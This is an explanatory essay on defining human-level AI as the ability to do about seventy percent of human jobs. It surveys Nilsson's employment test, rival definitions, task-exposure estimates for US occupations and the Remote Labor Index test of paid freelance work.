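# Human-level AI as the ability to do about seventy percent of human jobs, and how close current systems are

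## What it means to define human-level AI by the share of jobs it can do

Human-level artificial intelligence is AI that can do roughly what people can do, but the term has no agreed definition. Researchers have defined it at different times in terms of conversation, games, university courses and the complexity of the brain. Under other definitions, AI reaches human level when it can do a stated share of the jobs people now hold, at least as well as the people who hold them. The share considered here is about seventy percent, taken across all employment, from programming, engineering and industrial process design to driving and the manual work for which a machine needs a body.

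Whether AI has reached human level depends on the measure, and by some measures it already has. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a *Nature* comment reposted on the website Conffab, concludes that machines now seem able to pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to convince people in conversation that it is human. But passing that test does little to show whether a machine could do the job of a paralegal or a dishwasher. *Beyond the Turing Test*, a post on the blog Am I Stronger Yet?, proposes asking instead whether AI can "hold down a job".

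One advantage of measuring AI by jobs is that employers already judge whether work has been done properly, so AI researchers don't have to invent the standard. Wages also give a rough idea of what the work is worth. And memorisation is less likely to be enough to do a job than to pass an exam. *Toward Better AI Milestones*, from the same blog, gives the example of OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4, which could pass the American bar exam although it lacked the memory, reliable extended reasoning and firm grasp of facts that a practising lawyer needs. According to the post, GPT-4 could pass because it had memorised a huge amount of training material and because bar exam questions, unlike clients' problems, come with all the context needed to answer them.

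Ernest Davis, a computer scientist writing for the OECD, explains this by pointing out that examiners design tests to tell one human being from another, and so take for granted that everyone taking them has the basic features of human intelligence. Someone who passes the bar exam can almost certainly remember a client's name from one week to the next, so examiners don't need to test for that. We can't infer the same of a machine that passes. Chess misled people in a similar way. *What is AGI?* (2013), published by MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, cites Allen Newell and his co-authors, who wrote in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. Machines later beat the best human players without having general intelligence.

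### Nilsson's employment test

The job-based definition goes back to Nils Nilsson, a Stanford computer scientist and an early leader of AI research. Nilsson (1984), in *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income*, described a new class of machines for tasks that require reasoning, judgment and perception, and asked whether they would cause unemployment. His 2005 *AI Magazine* article, "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!", proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", which AI programs would pass by performing the jobs that people ordinarily perform. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reproduces the central passage, in which Nilsson measures progress by "the fraction of these jobs that can be acceptably performed by machines".

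The same anniversary issue of the magazine carried a rival article, *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?* (Cohen, 2005), which judged tests by whether they help researchers make progress. Nilsson's fraction does fairly well on that criterion because it can rise gradually, whereas Turing's test is pass or fail.

Nilsson took a sample of 22 jobs from America's Job Bank, a public list that had more than 1,500 entries, according to the slides of his later lecture, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008). The sample includes computer programmer, financial examiner and paralegal, as well as dishwasher, roofer's helper, home health aide, and marriage and family counsellor. In his history of the field, Nilsson (2010) confirmed that he had meant every kind of paid work, "from skilled and unskilled labor to managerial and office work". He expected some of his colleagues to call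 the test far too difficult, and replied by asking what else human-level AI could mean, since humans do all of those things.

MIRI notes that Nilsson's article begins by requiring programs to perform the jobs but later requires only the capability to automate them, partly because many of today's jobs will disappear anyway, as the manufacture of buggy whips did. The test measures the fraction of jobs machines could do but sets no pass mark, so anyone who wants a threshold has to add one. Nilsson's own phrases suggest different ones. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) adopted his goal for its research roadmap and quoted his abstract, where human-level AI implies that "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay could be automated". His retort to his colleagues sounds more like all of them.

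MIRI suggested drawing up a canonical list of economically important jobs and a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for an American commercial driver's licence. This would make the employment test practicable, but it would also bring back the old weakness, because a model can memorise the material for a written exam on the rules of the road. The driving exam is better because the candidate has to drive. Exams that more closely resemble the work itself preserve more of the original case for the employment test, but they also cost more to run.

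Some people object to pursuing human-level AI. Nilsson reports that the researchers Pat Hayes and Ken Ford consider it the wrong goal because programs already outperform people in many areas, aeroplanes fly without mimicking birds, and the world has no shortage of human beings. Responding to Nilsson's claim, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) warns of a "Turing Trap", in which machines that automate labour instead of augmenting it concentrate wealth and power and leave everyone else with no means of improving their position. Someone who accepts both objections to pursuing the threshold could still want to know how close machines are to it.

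### Tasks, occupations and jobs

Discussions of AI and work can easily go wrong when writers confuse tasks, occupations and jobs. A task is one unit of work, such as checking a citation or packing a box. An occupation, such as paralegal or hand packer, is a type of work made up of many tasks. A job is one person's position in an occupation.

Researchers have studied automation by occupation and by task. In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) estimated a probability of computerisation for each of 702 detailed occupations. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), at the research group MIT FutureTech, are evaluating AI on more than 3,000 tasks derived from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations, and have collected over 17,000 judgments from workers in the relevant jobs. All of the tasks are text-based, so the results apply to paralegals but hardly at all to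 roofers' helpers.

Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. A job with high exposure may still need a person. If AI could do seventy percent of the tasks in every occupation, average exposure would be seventy percent, but AI might still be unable to do any job from beginning to end. The job-share threshold, which is the share of jobs AI must be able to do to count as human-level, refers to whole jobs.

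The definition also concerns capability, which is what a system can do when tested, rather than adoption, which is what employers use it for. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024) make this distinction one of their principles in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper about artificial general intelligence (AGI, a near-synonym of human-level AI). They argue that a definition should rest on potential because legal, ethical and social obstacles can keep a technically able system out of use. Conversely, *Toward Better AI Milestones* expects some firms to deploy AI before it is ready, so the fact that a machine has displaced a worker does not prove that it can do the work.

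### Other definitions based on work

Several later definitions also use work as the yardstick, and their bars differ more than a quick reading suggests.

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom needed a definition of human-level AI for their poll of four groups of AI experts in 2012 and 2013. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), they call it high-level machine intelligence. According to AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, the definition was a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Read literally, "most" requires only a little more than half. The definition also counts professions rather than workers, so an occupation with a thousand members counts as much as one with a million.

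AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts about AI, helped to run a larger survey in 2016 that kept the term "high-level machine intelligence" but set a much higher standard for it. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the survey's definition, which is met when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". According to AI Impacts (2014), on a page that the group has since updated, the organisers softened this by telling respondents to ignore any aspect of a task for which being human is an intrinsic advantage, such as acceptance as a jury member, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the survey also asked about the same point through a series of questions on particular occupations, leading up to the full automation of labour, when machines could do every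 occupation better and more cheaply than people.

OpenAI's 2018 charter, which Morris and colleagues quote, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This most naturally refers to a share of the value of work, so an hour of a surgeon's time counts for more than an hour of a dishwasher's. A system might then meet the definition by outperforming humans at better-paid work, even if most workers had jobs it could not do. Morris and colleagues like that the definition is based on performance and offers a possible way to measure AGI, but they object that it may miss parts of intelligence that have no well-defined price, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence.

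Their own scheme has several levels instead of a single threshold. A system is a "Competent AGI" when it performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and an "Expert" one when it reaches the 90th percentile. They place OpenAI's threshold higher still, at the level they call "Exceptional". They think being able to do physical tasks makes a system more general but is not a prerequisite for AGI. So by their definition, a machine could be a Competent AGI without being able to do any of the manual jobs on Nilsson's list.

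### Where seventy percent stands

None of these definitions mentions seventy percent. They require "most", "every" or "all" jobs, except Nilsson's, which uses a fraction but sets no threshold. None of the nine earlier formulations that Morris and colleagues review gives a numerical share of jobs. Turing used the figure in 1950, but for a prediction unrelated to employment. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, he predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of telling machine from human after five minutes of questions. Seventy percent of jobs is a chosen threshold, stricter than a literal "most" and much looser than "all".

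Nilsson's sample roughly shows what different cutoffs would require. Nine of his 22 jobs are mainly reading, writing, calculating and talking: the meeting planner, receptionist, financial examiner, programmer, sales engineer, paralegal, proofreader, geographer and family counsellor. Another nine need hands or a physical presence: the cleaner, roofer's helper, farm worker, dishwasher, home health aide, engine repairer, machine assembler, security guard and packer. The library assistant, lodging manager, tour guide and retail salesperson fall in between. Others would sort a few jobs differently. The table assumes that machines master the desk jobs first and the manual ones last.

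| Bar | Jobs needed, of 22 | What machines would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 11 | The nine desk and conversation jobs and two of the mixed ones |
| 70 percent | 16 | All thirteen desk and mixed jobs, and three manual jobs |
| 90 percent | 20 | All thirteen desk and mixed jobs, and seven of the nine manual jobs |
| 100 percent | 22 | Every job on the list |

The sample counts each job title once, however many people hold it, so the proportions for a real workforce will differ. The order in which jobs are automated could differ too, since robots might learn to pack boxes before software can do marriage counselling competently. The sample is still a useful rough guide. Software with very little robotics could come close to fifty percent. It could not reach seventy percent even if it did every desk job perfectly, and at ninety percent machines would have to do most manual work too.

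A bar of one hundred percent is a different sort of requirement, because a single exception is enough to fail it. AI Impacts gives the example of waiters. If a small part of the public prefers human waiters, machines cannot entirely compete for that job, even though this matters little. Economists have also looked for kinds of work that machines cannot do at all. Knight First Amendment Institute's *What Will Remain for People to Do* describes two of these candidates, tasks that rest on tacit knowledge, which people struggle to put into words, and tasks that call for social intelligence. If either limit holds in even a few occupations, machines will never reach one hundred percent, though they could still reach seventy percent with a fair number of such exceptions.

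The best argument for a threshold of around seventy percent is that it includes physical work without requiring AI to be able to replace every waiter. The exact number is arbitrary, since nothing in particular changes between 69 and 71 percent. Reporting Nilsson's fraction, the share of jobs AI can do, gives more information than reporting only whether AI has passed the threshold.

### What the definition leaves open

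Two people could agree on the seventy percent threshold and still disagree about whether a system had reached it, because the threshold leaves several choices open.

One question is whether a single system has to do all the jobs. Nilsson argued for general-purpose systems that people could teach, instead of a special-purpose machine for each trade. Adams and colleagues show why the difference matters with the example of Watson, the IBM program that beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Moving its technology to insurance or call-centre work would have taken significant reprogramming, which they compare to brain surgery on a person who faces a new kind of task. The 2016 survey's definition refers to "machines" in the plural, which allows a different one for each occupation. MIRI concedes that requiring one system to pass every exam is a little unfair, as probably no human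 could pass them all. A single system is the natural requirement for studying general intelligence, but a collection is enough for studying labour, because an employer who needs a driver does not need the same machine to proofread.

Whether physical work counts changes the result more than any other choice. Seventy percent of non-physical jobs is a much lower bar than seventy percent of all jobs. To meet the lower bar on Nilsson's list, a system would need to do ten of the thirteen desk and mixed jobs, which is 45 percent of all the jobs listed. Nilsson plainly included manual labour, Morris and colleagues plainly exclude it, and OpenAI's phrase could be read either way. Morris and colleagues infer from OpenAI closing its robotics division in 2021 that the company did not mean physical work, but that seems thin evidence about a sentence written in 2018.

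A definition of human-level AI also has to specify whom the machine is compared with. Müller and Bostrom's "typical human" is an awkward comparison, because a typical human cannot do a geographer's job at all. Morris and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so a system that writes English is compared with people who are literate and fluent in English. The job-share definition does something similar when it compares the machine with people who hold the job. Even then, matching the median worker is easier than matching the best one, and Nilsson's "acceptably" may be a lower standard than either, because employers keep many workers who are below the median.

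Quality is hard to separate from price. AI Impacts imagines an AI that replaces every hairdresser in society with haircuts that are slightly worse in some respects but extremely cheap. If that does not count as human-level, machines could in principle replace all workers before human-level AI existed. If it does count, it is difficult to say how much worse the haircuts may be. AI Impacts also considers a system that reproduces human behaviour for ten billion dollars a year, which would matter scientifically but replace no workers. The 2016 survey's definition required machines to be cheaper than workers, while Nilsson's test has no cost requirement. A capability result that omits running cost is incomplete as support for a claim about employment.

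Supervision raises a similar problem. Human workers get help from managers and colleagues, so requiring AI to be "unaided" or "highly autonomous" could hold it to a stricter standard than people meet. *Toward Better AI Milestones*, in discussing AI that decides on customer refunds, offers the sensible rule that the AI should work under no more oversight than a human employee would. But if one person supervises twenty machines, each doing what a worker used to do, it is still not obvious whether the machines have taken over twenty jobs or nineteen.

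### Jobs change as machines take over tasks

The main objection to any definition of this kind is that the jobs themselves will change. José Hernández-Orallo, an AI researcher writing for the OECD, argues from the historical record that AI's first effect will be to transform work, not replace it, and to create new occupations and tasks, some for people alone and some for people and machines together. Davis adds that a new technology seldom just does what the worker did, and often transforms the whole process.

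*Toward Better AI Milestones* shows how the use of AI can badly distort a measure of its progress. Suppose we score AI by the percentage of open requests for improvement on public software projects that it can resolve. As soon as AI can handle a type of request, people use it to clear all requests of that type. Only the requests AI cannot yet handle stay open, so the score remains near zero however good the AI becomes. The post calls such milestones "self-polluting". Jobs behave the same way. When software takes over a paralegal's document searches, the paralegal may keep the job but spend more of it interviewing clients. Anyone who later tests AI against the new job description will find that it still cannot do a paralegal's job.

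The obvious reply is to fix the list of occupations and their tasks as they were in a stated year, then measure what share of them machines can do now. Because the list doesn't change, an increase in that share reflects progress in what machines can do. Nilsson makes a similar point about buggy whips, that a machine able to make them would deserve credit even though nobody wants them anymore.

Freezing the list also has drawbacks, two of which the post mentions in a footnote about software. A snapshot can preserve the open requests, but not the people who maintain the project and decide whether a solution is good enough. Solutions to old requests also tend to end up in the training data for later models, which makes memorising a problem again. The first drawback is probably worse for jobs than for software requests, since much of a job consists of dealing with colleagues and customers, whose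 habits will have changed. A frozen list also becomes less interesting with age, because a high score on the jobs of 1950 would be little guide to what people could still earn a living at today.

Answering that last question requires a current list of jobs, including the new ones. *The Future of Work*, an essay in the magazine Pacific Standard, accepts that automation will create more jobs but argues that machines will also be able to do many of them, so employment may not rise. If this is right, changes in the set of jobs protect workers less than the objection suggests. However, this is a prediction, and the essay presents it as a belief. A fixed list of jobs could not confirm it, because the list would leave out the new jobs.

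## How the seventy percent is counted

Nobody has tested AI on every job in an economy, so researchers estimate the share it can do. They break each occupation into tasks, rate AI's ability to do each task, and add up the ratings across the workforce. To get a share of jobs, they also need to decide how much of an occupation AI must be able to do before the whole job counts. Estimates for the United States range from 18 to 57 percent, largely because researchers made different choices at these steps.

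### From tasks to jobs

Most American studies take their tasks from O*NET, the Department of Labor's catalogue, which describes what distinguishes an occupation better than it describes a working day. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* sorted a random sample of work messages from ChatGPT Business users and matched only 21.8 percent to tasks associated with the user's own occupation. Another 16.8 percent concerned tasks from other occupations, and 61.5 percent were generic work such as writing emails and scheduling. Chatbot messages are a poor sample of working time because physical work such as mopping floors isn't done through a chatbot, but they suggest that a lot of office work falls outside the tasks that define an occupation.

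Next, someone has to rate the tasks. Raters have included experts on language models, people recruited for online surveys, and language models themselves. It matters even more whether they rate AI's ability to do a task without a person or its ability to help a person do the task in half the time. The ratings that researchers reuse most are about saving time.

Researchers then combine the ratings into a score for each occupation, usually giving more weight to tasks that take up more of the week. Suppose a job has ten tasks and AI can do nine of them, but the tenth takes half the worker's time. AI can do 90 percent of the job if we count tasks, but only 50 percent if we count hours.

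In symbols, let aᵢⱼ be the rating of task i in occupation j, from 0 (AI cannot do it) to 1 (AI can), and let tᵢⱼ be the share of working time that the task takes. The occupation's score is:

Eⱼ = Σᵢ tᵢⱼ aᵢⱼ

Let wⱼ be the weight of the occupation, such as the number of people who work in it. Average exposure across the economy is then:

Average exposure = Σⱼ wⱼEⱼ ÷ Σⱼ wⱼ

To calculate the share of jobs, we also need a cutoff, c. Let Dⱼ be 1 if the occupation's score is at least c, and 0 if it is lower. Then:

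Share of jobs AI can do = Σⱼ wⱼDⱼ ÷ Σⱼ wⱼ

AI reaches the job-share threshold when this last figure is at least 0.7. If AI has to be able to do the whole job, c is 1, and a few awkward tasks can make a large difference. Richmond (2026) mentions in *The AI jobs transition framework*, a report for OpenAI, that training users and meeting with management are two O*NET tasks of software developers with lower exposure to AI. If AI could do everything developers do except these two tasks, a cutoff of 1 would exclude the entire occupation, while a slightly lower cutoff might include it.

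The share also depends on how occupations are weighted. According to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), the United States had 1.7 million software developers, 2.1 million heavy-truck drivers, and 4.3 million home health and personal care aides in May 2025. If AI could do only the developers' job, it could do 33 percent of these three occupations but only 21 percent of the jobs in them. Weighted by wages, the share would be 47 percent, because developers earn an average of $148,100 a year and aides earn $36,120. (These annual wages assume full-time work, so the actual wage share would differ somewhat.) The job-share threshold refers to jobs, so the natural weight is the number of workers.

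### Two economies with the same exposure

In a hypothetical "even" economy, AI can do 70 percent of the tasks in every job. In a hypothetical "split" economy, it can do all the tasks in 70 percent of jobs and none in the rest. Both examples assume, for simplicity, that all tasks take the same amount of time.

| Measure | Even economy | Split economy |
|---|---|---|
| Average exposure | 70% | 70% |
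| Share of jobs in which AI can do at least half the tasks | 100% | 70% |
| Share of jobs in which AI can do every task | 0% | 70% |

In the even economy, AI makes workers more productive but cannot do anyone's whole job. Someone with a 40-hour week hands 28 hours of work to AI and keeps 12. If the remaining tasks take as long as before, the worker can get at most 40/12, or about 3.3, times as much done. In general, if AI does a share p of the work, a worker can produce at most 1/(1 − p) times as much, which is 10 times as much when p is 90 percent and 100 times when it is 99 percent. Actual gains would be smaller because checking the AI's work takes time.

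People in the even economy could still lose their jobs. If customers bought no more than before, employers could produce the same output with 30 percent of the staff, and as many people would be out of work as if AI had replaced 70 percent of workers. If customers bought 3.3 times as much, everyone could keep their jobs. AI has the same abilities in both cases, and they don't meet the job-share threshold.

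Suppose every job has 20 tasks, and the tasks AI can't do are scattered among jobs at random. If AI could do 95 percent of all tasks, it could do every task in only about 36 percent of jobs (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). To do 70 percent of jobs, it would need to do about 98.2 percent of tasks. The real requirement is probably lower, because tasks that are difficult for AI are concentrated in some occupations, such as roofing, and rare in others, such as proofreading.

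### Where the jobs are

The occupations that come up most often in discussions of AI employ a small share of workers. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 155.5 million jobs in May 2025. Of these, 2.2 million were in software and web development, programming and testing, 4.4 million were in driving motor vehicles, and 1.8 million were in engineering. Together they account for 8.3 million jobs, or 5.3 percent of the total. Adding all other computer, mathematical, architectural and engineering occupations raises the share to 7.9 percent.

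The largest occupation is home health and personal care aides, followed by retail salespersons, then fast food and counter workers. The table lists these and some other large occupations, with three technical or driving occupations for comparison.

| Occupation | Jobs, May 2025 | Share of all jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Home health and personal care aides | 4.3 million | 2.8% |
| Retail salespersons | 3.9 million | 2.5% |
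| Fast food and counter workers | 3.9 million | 2.5% |
| General and operations managers | 3.5 million | 2.3% |
| Registered nurses | 3.4 million | 2.2% |
| Freight, stock and material movers, by hand | 3.0 million | 1.9% |
| Stockers and order fillers | 2.8 million | 1.8% |
| Janitors and cleaners | 2.2 million | 1.4% |
| Heavy-truck drivers | 2.1 million | 1.3% |
| Software developers | 1.7 million | 1.1% |
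| Chemical engineers | 21,070 | 0.01% |

Eight of the ten largest occupations pay less than the average wage, so they count for less under definitions based on the value of work, such as the one in OpenAI's charter, than under one based on the number of jobs. Chemical engineers, who do much of the world's process design, hold about one in 7,400 American jobs. An AI that could do all their work would be a remarkable achievement but would barely change the share of jobs that AI can do.

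Seventy percent of 155.5 million jobs is about 109 million. Healthcare, food service, construction, teaching and library work, cleaning and groundskeeping, and material moving (which includes warehouse work) account for 59 million jobs, or 38 percent. If AI could do every other job, including those of all drivers, managers, shop assistants and factory workers, it would reach 62 percent. To reach seventy, it would also have to do 12.6 million of the jobs in those six fields, or about one in five. A few of those could be desk jobs, such as keeping medical records, but most would require physical work or looking after people.

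The share of work that people can do remotely is a rough guide to how far software could get without robots. Frey and Osborne cite the economist Alan Blinder's 2009 estimate that 22 to 29 percent of American jobs could be moved abroad, either already or within a decade or two. Blinder excluded jobs that require a specific location or face-to-face communication. Video calls have improved since then, so the share is probably higher now, but it would have to more than double to reach seventy percent. The guide is rough because some jobs that people can't do remotely can still be automated. Frey and Osborne give the example of cashiers, who have to be in the shop but whose work self-service checkouts can largely do.

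The figure of 155.5 million leaves out the self-employed, household workers and most of agriculture. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) uses a broader total of 170.3 million for 2025, which would raise the seventy percent threshold from 109 million jobs to 119 million. The bureau also expects the mix of jobs to change by 2035, with employment growing by 13.3 percent in healthcare support and shrinking by 4 percent in office and administrative support. If this happens, and researchers update their weights, the share of jobs AI can do could fall without AI getting any worse.

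### Estimates of what machines could do

In 2013, Frey and Osborne estimated that about 47 percent of American employment was at risk of computerisation. They estimated the probability that computer-controlled equipment could take over each of 702 occupations, using O*NET data on the occupations' characteristics and a Gaussian process classifier, a statistical method that assigns a probability to each case. The 47 percent is therefore the share of workers in the at-risk occupations, not a share of tasks. They were trying to identify what was technically possible, and acknowledged that they couldn't fully capture the other factors behind decisions to automate.

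They also predicted that machines would soon take over legal writing and truck driving, but not persuasion. Recent progress gave them some reason to expect this of driving. In 2004, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane found it hard to imagine anyone discovering the rules for a left turn against oncoming traffic, but six years later Google announced that it had modified several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves. American employers still had 2.1 million heavy-truck drivers in May 2025, so adoption, at least, has been much slower than "soon" suggests.

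The prediction about legal writing has been more accurate, at least about what AI can do. According to OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), AI can already draft contracts and summarise evidence, although clients still need lawyers to exercise judgment and take responsibility. The evidence on persuasion is mixed. OpenAI still treats persuasion as a possible reason to need a person, but lists telemarketers among the occupations that could be at higher risk of automation.

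Total employment in the United States grew by 10.9 percent between 2015 and 2025, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics. This is evidence against reading the 47 percent as a forecast of mass unemployment. It does not refute the estimate itself, because a job can be technically possible to automate for years before an employer automates it. The AI company Anthropic notes that most of the jobs Blinder identified as vulnerable also still had healthy employment growth a decade later.

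In the 2023 paper *GPTs are GPTs*, by Tyna Eloundou and three co-authors, human experts and GPT-4 rated O*NET tasks by whether a large language model could at least halve the time each one takes. A task scores 1 if the model could do this alone, 0.5 if it would need additional software, and 0 otherwise. The paper also includes a stricter version that scores tasks needing additional software as 0, and a looser version that scores them as 1.

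These ratings measure whether AI can help with a task, which is a much lower standard than doing it. If every task in an occupation scored 1, the occupation's exposure would be 100 percent, but that would guarantee only that workers could produce twice as much, and each task might still need a person.

### What AI could do and what people use it for

A March 2026 Anthropic study by Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory compares these theoretical ratings with how people use Claude. For computer and mathematical occupations, theoretical exposure was 94 percent and observed exposure was 33 percent. Anthropic describes the theoretical figure as the share of tasks that language models could perform, but it comes from Eloundou's ratings, which measure whether AI could speed up a task.

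The observed exposure measure starts with tasks that AI could theoretically speed up and keeps those that appear often enough in work-related use of Claude. A task counts in full if the use is fully automated and for half if Claude assists a person. The measure averages the tasks in each occupation, weighted by the time they take, and the occupations in each group, weighted by employment. Computer programmers have the highest score, at 75 percent, and data entry keyers are at 67 percent.

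The gap between 94 and 33 percent may exist because employers have been slow to use AI for work it can already do, or because the ratings were too generous and AI isn't good enough at these tasks. Anthropic acknowledges both explanations, along with legal constraints, the need for specific software and the need for people to check the results. One of its examples is authorising drug refills, which Eloundou's raters considered fully exposed. Anthropic had not observed Claude doing this, but thinks the rating is probably right. We can't tell from the gap alone how many of the other unobserved tasks were also rated correctly.

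Observed exposure also misses some AI use, because it counts only the use of one company's models. It may still be more relevant to employment than the theoretical ratings. Occupations with 10 percentage points more observed exposure have projected job growth about 0.6 points lower, while the theoretical ratings alone show no such relationship. But this is only a comparison with official projections, and Anthropic calls the relationship slight.

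According to the study, 30 percent of workers are in occupations with no observed exposure, such as cooks, bartenders, lifeguards and dishwashers. So even if AI could do the entire job of everyone whose work appears in the data, it would only just reach seventy percent.

### Which jobs would still need a person

OpenAI's framework tries to get from tasks to jobs by adding two questions to the usual one about exposure. Can AI do much of what the occupation involves? Does the job still need someone to carry it out, oversee it or answer for the result? And if AI makes the service cheaper, will demand rise enough to keep as many people in work? Richmond applies these questions to 921 occupations and sorts the jobs into four groups. (The report gives the number of jobs as 147.9 million in one place and 153.7 million in another.)

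| Group | Share of jobs | Theoretical exposure | Exposure seen in ChatGPT use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher automation risk | 18% | 90.0% | 23.8% |
| Likely to reorganise | 24% | 67.1% | 14.9% |
| Could grow with AI | 12% | 72.4% | 22.7% |
| Less immediate change | 46% | 27.4% | 6.4% |

Averaging the four groups, weighted by their share of jobs, gives a theoretical exposure of about 54 percent for the whole workforce. But only 18 percent of jobs are in the group at higher automation risk. The two percentages differ because of the rules used to convert the same task ratings into figures for jobs.

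Richmond used the OpenAI model GPT-5.4 to judge whether a person is necessary. A person may be needed because the work is physical, requires a licence or accountability, or depends for its value on a human relationship. Not all of these reasons concern what AI can do. A plumber's job is physical, so software can't do it without a body. But most jurisdictions require a human to certify court transcripts, and that requirement would apply even if an AI produced flawless ones. It would make sense for a count of what AI can do to ignore purely legal requirements. Relationships are harder to classify, since patients may value a nurse's company partly because the nurse is human.

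The question about demand concerns employment, not whether AI can do the job. OpenAI's models estimated how much more of each occupation's output customers would buy if it became 10 percent cheaper. Suppose AI reduces both the labour needed for each unit of output and its price by 10 percent. If customers then buy 8 percent more, the estimate for home health aides, employment falls by about 3 percent (1.08 × 0.9 ≈ 0.97). If they buy 15 percent more, employment rises by 3.5 percent.

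Richmond describes these estimates as rough. For teachers, the model's estimates of elasticity (the percentage change in demand for each one percent change in price) ranged from −0.3 to −0.45, but a study of Wisconsin found −0.72. The category for software developers is also somewhat uncertain. Richmond names them among the occupations with the most elastic demand, which would point to growth, while OpenAI's summary gives them as an example of a job likely to reorganise.

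Without the question about demand, some of the jobs that could grow might move into the group at higher automation risk, raising its share from 18 percent to at most 30 percent. Even 30 percent would not be the share of jobs that AI can do from start to finish, because an occupation can count as highly exposed without being completely exposed. On one of Richmond's charts, the cutoff is about 15 hours of strongly AI-applicable work in a 40-hour week. Richmond also says the categories are not forecasts of job losses. Between early 2024 and early 2026, unemployment rose most among workers in the group with less immediate change, by 0.6 percentage points, compared with 0.3 in each of the other groups.

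### Why the estimates differ so much

Estimates differ in whether they include robots. *Agents, robots, and us*, a McKinsey report (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2025), estimates that technologies already demonstrated could in theory automate activities that take up about 57 percent of American work hours. These technologies include machines for physical work and some that don't use AI. The figure is close to the 54 percent average exposure in OpenAI's data, but McKinsey's covers activities that robots or software could automate, while OpenAI's covers tasks that a language model could make faster.

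| Source | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | 47% | Employment in occupations at risk of computerisation |
| Yee and colleagues | 57% | Work hours that existing technology, including robots, could automate |
| Anthropic, theoretical | 94% | Exposure of computer and mathematical work to language models |
| Anthropic, observed | 33% | The part of that work that appears in use of Claude, with assistance counting for half |
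| Richmond | 18% | Jobs with high exposure, little need for a person, and too little growth in demand |

Anthropic's figures cover a single group of occupations that suits language models unusually well, so the 94 percent does not apply to the whole economy. The other figures do cover the whole workforce, but none of them measures the share of jobs in which AI can do every task. The 57 percent of hours could be spread across nearly all jobs, as in the even economy, or concentrated in fewer of them. Yee and colleagues say that the 57 percent is not a forecast of job losses and that adoption could take decades.

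The ratings are also old. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, which combines five measures of exposure, says its theoretical sources consider only AI capabilities available by the middle of 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic both use Eloundou's ratings, so their theoretical figures for 2026 have the same problem. Newer models would presumably score higher on many tasks. Richmond says AI can now train users and meet with management in some formats, and these were the software develop
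tasks with lower exposure.

Instead of giving a percentage, the bureau ranks occupations against each other on each measure and sorts them into four groups, from low to very high. TechInformed reports that 206 detailed occupations are in the highest group. That is about a quarter of the 831 the bureau covers, but it doesn't mean AI can do a quarter of occupations. Because the ranking is relative, some occupations would be in the highest group even if AI were bad at all of them.

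All five measures treat an occupation as a collection of independent tasks. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics points out that this ignores bottlenecks, where one unfinished task holds up the rest, and tasks that are easier to do together. Someone who reads a contract to negotiate it may notice things a summary would miss, so leaving the reading to an AI could make the negotiation worse. Accounting for costs would lower the numbers further, and the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate of the tasks worth automating within a decade is much lower than any of the figures above. Even without considering costs, adding up ratings of separate tasks can't show whether an AI could complete a whole job. Researchers can test this more directly by giving an AI a whole piece of work and judging the result.

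## Tests of whole pieces of paid computer work

Several organisations now give AI systems complete pieces of paid computer work and judge the results roughly as a client or employer would. One test consists mostly of real freelance projects. The best system completed 2.5 percent of the projects in October 2025 and a reported 41.3 percent in November 2026. In a second test, experts rated a model's work at least as good as a professional's about three times in four. In a third, no model produced work that an employer would accept from its staff.

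### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already done for paying clients. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, built the index with the data company Scale AI to test agents, which are AI models that work through many steps by themselves with tools such as a browser or design software.

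The researchers started from the 64 categories of work on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. They dropped categories that need physical work (such as local photography), take a long time to show results (search engine optimisation), or are hard to inspect in a web browser (back-end programming). They also left out work that involves talking to the client (such as tutoring) or being part of a team. They then recruited 358 freelancers, who had worked an average of 2,341 hours through Upwork, and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41. A few dozen more projects came from elsewhere. The final 240 projects cover 23 of Upwork's categories, including architecture, product design, game development, video and data analysis.

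Each project consists of a written brief, the files needed to do the work, and the finished work that the freelancer delivered. The average project took the freelancer 28.9 hours and cost $633, but half took less than 11.5 hours and half cost less than $200. Together, the projects took over 6,000 hours and were worth about $144,000. The freelancers reported their own hours. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) say these hours are somewhat realistic because they correlate well with the freelancers' pay.

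The agent gets the brief, the files, and a list of file formats the reviewers can open. Three reviewers then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the reviewers judge the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues considered using a detailed checklist for each project instead, but found that a design could satisfy the checklist and still fall short of professional standards.

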